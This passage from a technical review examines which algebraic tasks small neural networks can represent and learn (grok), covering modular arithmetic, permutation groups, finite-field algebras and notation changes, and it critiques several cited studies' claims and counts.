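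No training method could have avoided the 510 failures, so they add little to the algebraic proof. The 75 runs on representable tasks are more informative, because gradient descent found a solution in almost all of them, which the theorem does not guarantee.

Kam and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 256 hidden units and one-hot inputs on the same 39 tasks. It memorised all of them and grokked the four nonlinear tasks, with test accuracy lagging 3,700 to 7,500 steps behind training accuracy. The tasks are therefore learnable. But the ReLU network also had a different output format, loss function and weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the restricted network's failures.

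### Narrowing an ordinary network

To connect the two kinds of network, Kam and colleagues trained ReLU networks on n + m with a bottleneck, a narrow linear layer that all information about the inputs has to pass through. They ran three seeds per width:

| Bottleneck width | Result | Median delay between fitting and generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | training accuracy stays at chance | – |
| 4 or 8 | memorises, no generalisation in 50,000 steps | – |
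| 16 | groks | 15,000 steps |
| 32 | groks | 7,250 steps |
| 64 | groks | 5,500 steps |
| 128 | groks | 5,250 steps |

They interpret the failures at widths 1 and 2 as the same kind of failure as in the restricted network, where the solution lies outside what the network can compute. At width 2, this is wrong. One number in the bottleneck can carry the ordinary sum T = n + m, and the other can carry the constant 1. Four ReLU units then suffice to compute

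R = T − p · (ReLU(T − p + 1) − ReLU(T − p))

and to pass on the constant. R equals T if T is below p, and T − p otherwise, so it is the correct answer. If output q has the value 2qR − q², the largest output is the one at q = R. For p = 5, n = 3 and m = 4, T is 7, R is 2, and the five outputs are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0.

A solution therefore exists at width 2, but training did not find it. For p = 97, some of the solution's output weights are as large as 2 · 96 · 97 = 18,624, and weight decay discourages weights of that size. The sweep shows that a bottleneck makes addition harder to learn, but not that it makes addition impossible to represent.

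The sweep's results also differ from those of the study that Kam and colleagues wanted to extend. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division. The smallest failed to fit the data, medium-sized ones generalised without delay, and larger ones grokked. In the bottleneck sweep, the middle range instead memorised without generalising, so a bottleneck and a small number of parameters seem to restrict a network in different ways. For several primes, the smallest transformers that succeeded were also slightly below the size that Song and Ye estimated was needed to memorise the training answers. A network may therefore fit its training data by learning the rule, without room to store each answer.

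### Letting the network choose its input points

The condition c₁ + c₂ = d depends on the fixed input points ωⁿ and ωᵐ. Kam and colleagues therefore also let training choose a complex number e₁(n) for each n and e₂(m) for each m. The binomial expansion still has d + 1 terms, each of the form

constant · e₁(n)^l · e₂(m)^(d−l)

The outputs form a p × p matrix with one row for each n and one column for each m. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of products, each a function of n times a function of m, that add up to it. Every term in the expansion is one such product, so the matrix has rank at most d + 1. The network can represent a task only if the matrix of the task's target values also has rank at most d + 1.

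For n² + m², the target is ω^(n²) · ω^(m²), a single product, so the rank is 1. With d = 2, the network can use the embeddings e₁(n) = ω^(n²) and e₂(m) = ω^(m²) and multiply them with two hidden units. For larger d, it can use the term e₁(n) · e₂(m)^(d−1), with e₂(m) chosen so that e₂(m)^(d−1) = ω^(m²). The same construction works for every task of the form c₁n + c₂m.

For nm, the entry in row n and column m is ω^(nm). Modulo 3, the rows are

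1, 1, 1

1, ω, ω²

1, ω², ω

These rows are orthogonal to each other, as they are for every prime p, so the matrix has rank p. For p = 97, even the best approximation with d = 6 misses 90/97, or about 93%, of the target's squared strength.

Kam and colleagues repeated all 585 runs with learned input points, once starting from random points on the circle and once from the powers of ω. Both times, the networks solved 38 of the 39 tasks at every power, and only nm failed:

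| Power d | Tasks solved, fixed points | Tasks solved, learned points | Steps to solve 90% of representable tasks, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 38 | 3,800 |
| 3 | 4 | 38 | 6,100 |
| 4 | 5 | 38 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 38 | 7,200 |
| 6 | 7 | 38 | 7,900 |

Most networks still generalised as soon as they fitted their training data. This happened in 186 of the 190 solved combinations of task and power with the random start, and in 177 with the other start. The networks took longer to find suitable input points as d increased, but rarely went through a phase of pure memorisation.

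### Whether multiplication is an irreducible obstruction

Kam and colleagues call nm the irreducible obstruction because it fails for every choice of input points. But they varied only the inputs. They still required the answer q to appear at ω^q, which places the answers around the circle in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, an order that suits addition.

Suppose that the target for a nonzero answer q is instead the character

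χ(q) = exp(2πi log q/(p−1))

which places the answers in the order of their discrete logarithms. The target for multiplication is then

χ(nm) = χ(n) · χ(m)

a single product, so the rank falls from p to 1. With d = 2, e₁(n) = χ(n) and e₂(m) = χ(m), two hidden units compute it exactly:

¼ · (χ(n) + χ(m))² − ¼ · (χ(n) − χ(m))² = χ(n) · χ(m)

For p = 7 and g = 3, the numbers 4 and 5 lie at 240° and 300°. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 6, and 4 · 5 equals 6 modulo 7. Zero can be included by placing it at the centre of the circle, both as an input and as an answer. Then χ(0) = 0, so any product with a zero factor is 0, and the matrix for the full table still has rank 1.

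With these targets, addition becomes the impossible task. The matrix χ(n + m) has rank p − 1, because χ has equal strength at every nonzero ordinary frequency and none at frequency 0. For p = 97 the rank is 96, so the network would need d to be at least 95. The theorem about nm is correct for outputs of the form ω^q, but the obstruction comes from that output encoding, not from multiplication.

Networks with one-hot outputs don't need anyone to choose an order for the answers, because each output has its own weights. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, predict that a transformer trained on multiplication places its inputs by logarithm and decodes the answer with a power of g. Their formula divides the circle into p steps, although logarithms need p − 1. Nguyen describes the scores in a trained transformer with the correct number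 of steps. Output q receives approximately

Σ A_k · cos(2πk(log n + log m − log q)/(p−1))

where the sum runs over the few frequencies the transformer uses and A_k is the strength of each. In this account the output weights follow log order too, an option that Kam and colleagues' network did not have.

With one-hot outputs, the relevant rank is also different. Shutman and colleagues treat a task as a three-dimensional table with an entry for every n, m and q, and count how many products u(n) · v(m) · w(q) are needed to build it. In a variant of the squared network, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers and supplies one such product, so a wider network can represent more tasks. In Kam and colleagues' network, the limit is d + 1 at every width.

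### What the proof implies for ordinary networks

A wide enough ordinary network can fit its training data whatever the task. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2r + c weights can fit any values assigned to r inputs of c numbers each. For the full table modulo 97 with one-hot inputs, that is 19,012 weights. The networks in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* that failed on non-separable polynomials modulo 97 had about 1.5 million weights. They reached 100% training accuracy but did not generalise, and Kam and colleagues' theorems do not cover that kind of failure.

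Kam and colleagues nevertheless write that the hypothesis in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* takes the same form as their own criterion, and that they prove one side of it for their network. But the two divide the tasks quite differently. The hypothesis counts nm as learnable. It also counts (n + m)², which ordinary networks learn easily, but whose target in the restricted network is

ω^(n²) · ω^(2nm) · ω^(m²)

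The middle factor has rank p, and the outer factors only rescale its rows and columns, which leaves the rank unchanged. The target for n² + nm + m² has rank p for the same reason. The restricted network therefore fails on both polynomials, so the rank criterion cannot explain why ordinary networks learn (n + m)² from 30% of the table but do poorly on n² + nm + m².

One possible explanation is that training does not find a solution the network could represent. *Symmetry in Time* (2026) gives an example with a recurrent network that evaluates expressions mixing sums and products modulo 5. With weights set by hand, the network keeps only three real numbers in memory and is exact at every length up to 1,000. To learn these weights, training would have to find the discrete logarithm of each residue and encode the same logarithms in two layers. Whether gradient descent can do this is an open question.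 A trained network with dense 16 × 16 matrices reached 99.3% accuracy on lengths from 40 to 256, but it did not use the compact exact solution.

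## Operations beyond a single cyclic group

Addition and multiplication of residues both reduce to rotation around a circle, where the order of the inputs makes no difference. When objects are rearranged, however, the order of the steps can change the result. Swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB.

Power and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which form 14,400 ordered pairs. The transformers generalised, but when they were trained on 25 to 30% of the pairs, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

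### From cosines to matrices

The cosine weights have a counterpart for permutations. A representation of a group gives every element x a square matrix ρ(x), such that

ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y)

For addition modulo p, ρ(n) can be the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle 2πkn/p, whose entries are cosines and sines of that angle, up to sign. Matrix products can depend on the order of the factors, so larger matrices can also represent groups in which order matters. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones that act separately. The irreducible representations correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. The group of permutations of five objects has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squares of these sizes add up to 120, the number of permutations.

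To find the answer, a network can give each output q the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(q)⁻¹

When q = xy, this matrix is the identity and its trace reaches its maximum. For the rotation matrices, the trace is 2cos(2πk(n+m−q)/p), which is the useful wave from the addition network.

For permutations, one of the 4 × 4 representations has a trace equal to the number of objects that xy and q put in the same place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and the best wrong answers, which are one swap away, score 2. This representation alone therefore separates the answers clearly, whereas a single frequency barely does so for addition modulo 97.

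The network is also small. With suitable axes, the trace is a sum of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 terms of the form

ρ(x)ᵢⱼ · ρ(y)ⱼₖ · ρ(q)ᵢₖ

Each term takes a pair of squared units, so a network with 128 hidden units can compose all 14,400 pairs without error.

Researchers disagree about whether trained networks work this way. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained a network with one layer of ReLU units on the same group and found that its input and output weights were lookup tables for just two of the representations. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied similar networks on permutations of five and six objects and concluded that they used a different algorithm, based on subgroups. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, and composing all its members with one fixed permutation gives a coset. Power and colleagues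 had already seen clusters in their network's output weights that were cosets of a subgroup with ten members.

The two accounts can describe the same weights. The 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 3 form a coset. A list of weights that is 1 for these permutations and 0 for all others is also one entry of the 5 × 5 permutation matrix, taken across all permutations. Subtracting the list's average leaves weights that belong entirely to the 4 × 4 representation. A Fourier spectrum alone therefore can't distinguish the two accounts for such weights.

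### What gradient descent provably learns

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) proved that training finds such features. It analysed Gromov's squared network for any finite group, with separate weights for the left and right inputs. From a random start, with probability one, every hidden unit ends up using a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is a different one.

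The theorem also describes what a unit takes from its representation. A 4 × 4 matrix has 16 entries, and a unit could in principle use any mixture of them. Instead, its three lists of weights settle into the pattern

u(x) = b · ρ(x)a

v(y) = a · ρ(y)c

w(q) = b · ρ(q)c

up to scale, where a, b and c are three directions, and for complex matrices the weights are the real parts. Each list reads one number off the matrix, and the shared direction a links the two inputs. If the directions are coordinate axes, the three weights are exactly one of the 64 terms above. For a cyclic group, the matrices are single complex numbers and the pattern reduces to Gromov's condition φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

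The proof simplifies training by assuming that it covers the complete table, follows the gradient continuously and keeps every weight vector at a fixed length. It also replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate while the outputs are small. He and colleagues show that the two versions of training stay close over any fixed period, but their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time. Because the theorem concerns the limit of infinite time, it strictly applies only to the approximate loss.

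The theorem also does not show that the units add up to a correct network. He and colleagues prove this for very wide networks only if the group is commutative and has no self-conjugate representation apart from the trivial one. The result does not cover multiplication of nonzero residues modulo an odd prime p, because p−1 is even and the group therefore has an alternating wave, which is its own conjugate. For noncommutative groups, the evidence is an experiment on a group of 21 elements, in which the network reached 100% accuracy on the pairs it had trained on. He and colleagues leave the split between training and test data, and therefore grokking, as an open problem.

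In their experiments on permutations of four objects, more units learned the larger representations than the smaller ones, even though smaller matrices allow a higher value of the quantity that training increases. A larger representation has more entries, so it tends to start with more of the random weights' strength, and training amplifies that lead.

### Algebras without a group

A group's operation is associative and has an identity element, and every element has an inverse. In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026) trained networks on operations that lack some of these properties to find out which ones matter.

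An algebra is a set whose elements can be added, scaled and multiplied, with multiplication distributing over addition. Every element is a combination of a few basis elements a₁, a₂ and so on, so the products of basis elements determine all others:

aᵢ · aⱼ = Σ Cᵢⱼₖ aₖ, summed over k

The numbers Cᵢⱼₖ form the structure tensor. For complex numbers modulo 7, the basis elements are 1 and i, and the tensor has eight entries:

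| Product | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 · 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 · i | 0 | 1 |
| i · 1 | 0 | 1 |
| i · i | 6 | 0 |

Modulo 7, the product of a + bi and c + di is (ac + 6bd) + (ad + bc)i, where the 6 stands for −1. For 2 + 3i and 4 + 5i, this gives 98 + 22i, which reduces to i.

Notsawo and colleagues use this algebra as their main example, but its nonzero elements still form a single cyclic group under multiplication. Since −1 has no square root modulo 7, every nonzero element has an inverse, and all 48 are powers of 2 + i. Taking logarithms to base 2 + i turns their multiplication into addition modulo 48. Changing a single entry of the tensor can destroy this structure, and such changes sometimes greatly shortened or lengthened the delay before grokking.

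For the main experiment, Notsawo and colleagues sorted all 7⁸ = 5,764,801 tensors of this size by three properties. Multiplying any element by a unit leaves that element unchanged.

| Associative | Commutative | Has a unit | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 996 |
| yes | yes | no | 1,741 |
| yes | no | no | 96 |
| no | yes | no | 114,912 |
| no | no | no | 5,647,056 |

The other three combinations don't occur at this size. The experiments used ten tensors from each of the five groups, with networks trained on 20% to 90% of the 2,401 pairs and two runs per setting. Networks trained on small fractions memorised their training pairs, while those trained on intermediate fractions generalised after a delay that shortened as the fraction grew.

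Networks learned fastest, and reached the lowest test loss, on the associative, commutative algebras listed as having no unit. The associative, non-commutative ones came second. The other three groups were almost indistinguishable, so algebras with all three properties were no easier than algebras with none. Notsawo and colleagues conclude that a unit can slow learning. They argue that a representation of an algebra with a unit must map the unit to the identity matrix, which leaves fewer solutions for training to find.

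This comparison is doubtful because the reported count of algebras with a unit, 996, is too low. Any of the 48 nonzero elements can be the unit. Once it is fixed, the only free choice is the square of one other basis element, which can take 49 values. That gives 48 × 49 = 2,352 algebras with a unit, all associative and commutative. The missing 1,356 must be among the 1,741 listed as having no unit. If Notsawo and colleagues drew their ten samples from that list, an average of nearly eight would have had a unit. A unit still did not visibly help, but the claim that it slows learning needs a new test.

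The associative algebras that really have no unit are easy for a simpler reason. Apart from the one in which every product is 0, the commutative ones all have the form

x · y = f(x) f(y) e

where f reduces an element to one residue and e is a fixed element. The network only has to multiply two residues modulo 7. In all 96 non-commutative cases, the product is f(x)y or f(y)x, so one of the inputs matters only through a single residue.

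Notsawo and colleagues found that test loss and time to generalise also rose with the tensor's rank, which they measured by arranging the tensor as a matrix with one row per output coordinate. With two coordinates, rank 1 means all products lie on one line, which leaves 7 possible answers instead of 49.

The effect of sparsity is less clear. They report in their results section that loss and time increase with the sparsity level, but conclude that sparsity often speeds up generalisation. Both statements could be true if the level measures the share of nonzero entries. Sparsity also depends on the choice of basis, unlike rank.

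The non-associative algebras are the most surprising successes, because they are not based on a group and each output coordinate is a sum of products, the kind of expression on which networks failed modulo 97. But their tables are far from random, since eight residues determine all 2,401 entries. Many answers also repeat, because multiplying x by a nonzero residue and dividing y by it leaves the product unchanged. Every pair of nonzero elements therefore belongs to a set of six pairs with the same answer. A network that memorised its training pairs and learned only this rule would get about 83% of unseen pairs right at a training fraction of 30%, and about 99% at 60%. Notsawo and colleagues count a network as having generalised at about 99%, so success at the higher fractions requires little more than memorisation and this rule.

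They also tested whether a formula linear in each input could predict a network's internal features for x · y from its features for x and y. For complex numbers modulo 7, the fit was poor before grokking and improved sharply as the network grokked, except in the transformer's embedding layer, where it hardly changed. In further runs, networks grokked two larger algebras that have a unit and in which the order of multiplication matters: 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 and upper triangular 2 × 2 matrices modulo 5.

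### One multiplication in several notations

A network that has learned an operation may still fail on the same operation in another notation. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From Symmetry to Invariance*, tested this on multiplication in a field of eight elements, an algebra in which division by anything except 0 is possible. Each element is written as three bits, whose meaning depends on which of the 168 ordered bases is chosen.

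Squaring every element of a basis gives another basis with the same multiplication table. In the basis (1, α, α²), where α³ = α + 1, the product of α and α² is 1 + α, so 010 times 001 is 110. The squared basis is (1, α², α⁴), and the product of its last two elements is α⁶ = 1 + α², which is also 110 in that basis. Squaring three times gives back the first basis, so the 168 bases form 56 sets of three, called Galois orbits. Two bases have the same table exactly when they are in the same orbit.

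Zhang and Zhang trained small two-layer transformers on two bases from each orbit and tested them on the third. Every rule in the test had therefore appeared in training under another basis. They repeated the experiments on 50 orbits of a field with 16 elements, where each orbit has four bases:

| Task on held-out bases | 8 elements | 16 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, given the orbit's label | 100% | 97.9% |
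| Multiply, given only the two numbers | 34.4% | 23.5% |
| Multiply, given the basis | 34.2% | 25.8% |
| Name the orbit of a basis | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Decide whether two bases share an orbit | 86.9% | 90.9% |
| Predict the squared basis exactly | 99.6% | 32.8% |
| Multiply, using an identifier built from predicted bases | 99.7% | 72.5% |

The first row is not evidence of transfer, because when the label replaced the basis, every test question had already occurred in training. In the third row, the basis determines the multiplication table, yet for eight elements the transformers did no better than choosing the most frequent answer for each pair of numbers, even on their training bases. When naming orbits, they memorised the training bases perfectly but did no better than guessing on the others.

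The networks did much better at relating one basis to another. They reached 86.9% on pairs of bases, where guessing would give 50%. They predicted the squared basis almost perfectly, but that task is very simple. In the fixed coordinates that Zhang and Zhang use, squaring turns the bits (x₀, x₁, x₂) into (x₀, x₂, x₁ + x₂). Of the nine bits that describe a basis, six are copies of input bits and three are sums of two bits modulo 2. Each held-out basis had also appeared in training as the correct answer for another basis.

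For the last row, Zhang and Zhang applied the transformer's learned squaring repeatedly to list a basis's orbit, chose the first member in dictionary order, and gave its identifier to a separately trained multiplication network. Using the squaring to identify the table was their own idea. With 16 elements, small errors in the predicted bases often led to the wrong identifier. Replacing the learned squaring with exact squaring raised accuracy from 72.5% to 97.3%, so the learned squaring caused most of the loss in accuracy.

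Zhang and Zhang also gave the transformers the steps of a general method: convert both numbers to a reference basis, multiply them there, and convert the result back. Networks trained separately on conversion and multiplication reached 91.2% on held-out bases with eight elements, but only 31.1% on those with 16. People had fixed the order of the steps, as in the assembled network for polynomials.

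### Widening the separable form

Composing permutations is a clear example of a learnable operation outside the separable form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)). Suppose that a clock with 120 hours were enough for permutations of five objects. Composing every permutation with the identity e gives 120 different answers, so each answer q would have its own hour H(q), and

H(xy) = g₁(x) + g₂(y)

Setting y = e gives g₁(x) = H(x) − g₂(e), and setting x = e gives g₂(y) = H(y) − g₁(e). H(xy) would then equal H(x) + H(y) minus a constant. Swapping x and y doesn't change this expression, so the order of multiplication would never matter, which is false.

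Learning an operation table doesn't require a cyclic group. A more general construction would replace modular addition with composition in any small group, and the cosines with the entries of the group's representation matrices. The staged constructions for long sums generalize in the same way.

Even the broader form does not cover the non-associative algebras. Before treating a network's success as evidence that it can do without such structure, researchers should check whether a few features make the operation simple. For example, complex numbers modulo 7 have logarithms, the algebras without a unit depend on single residues, and squaring a basis mostly copies bits. For the non-associative algebras, the repeated answers explain only part of the success, and Notsawo and colleagues did not identify the features their networks used.
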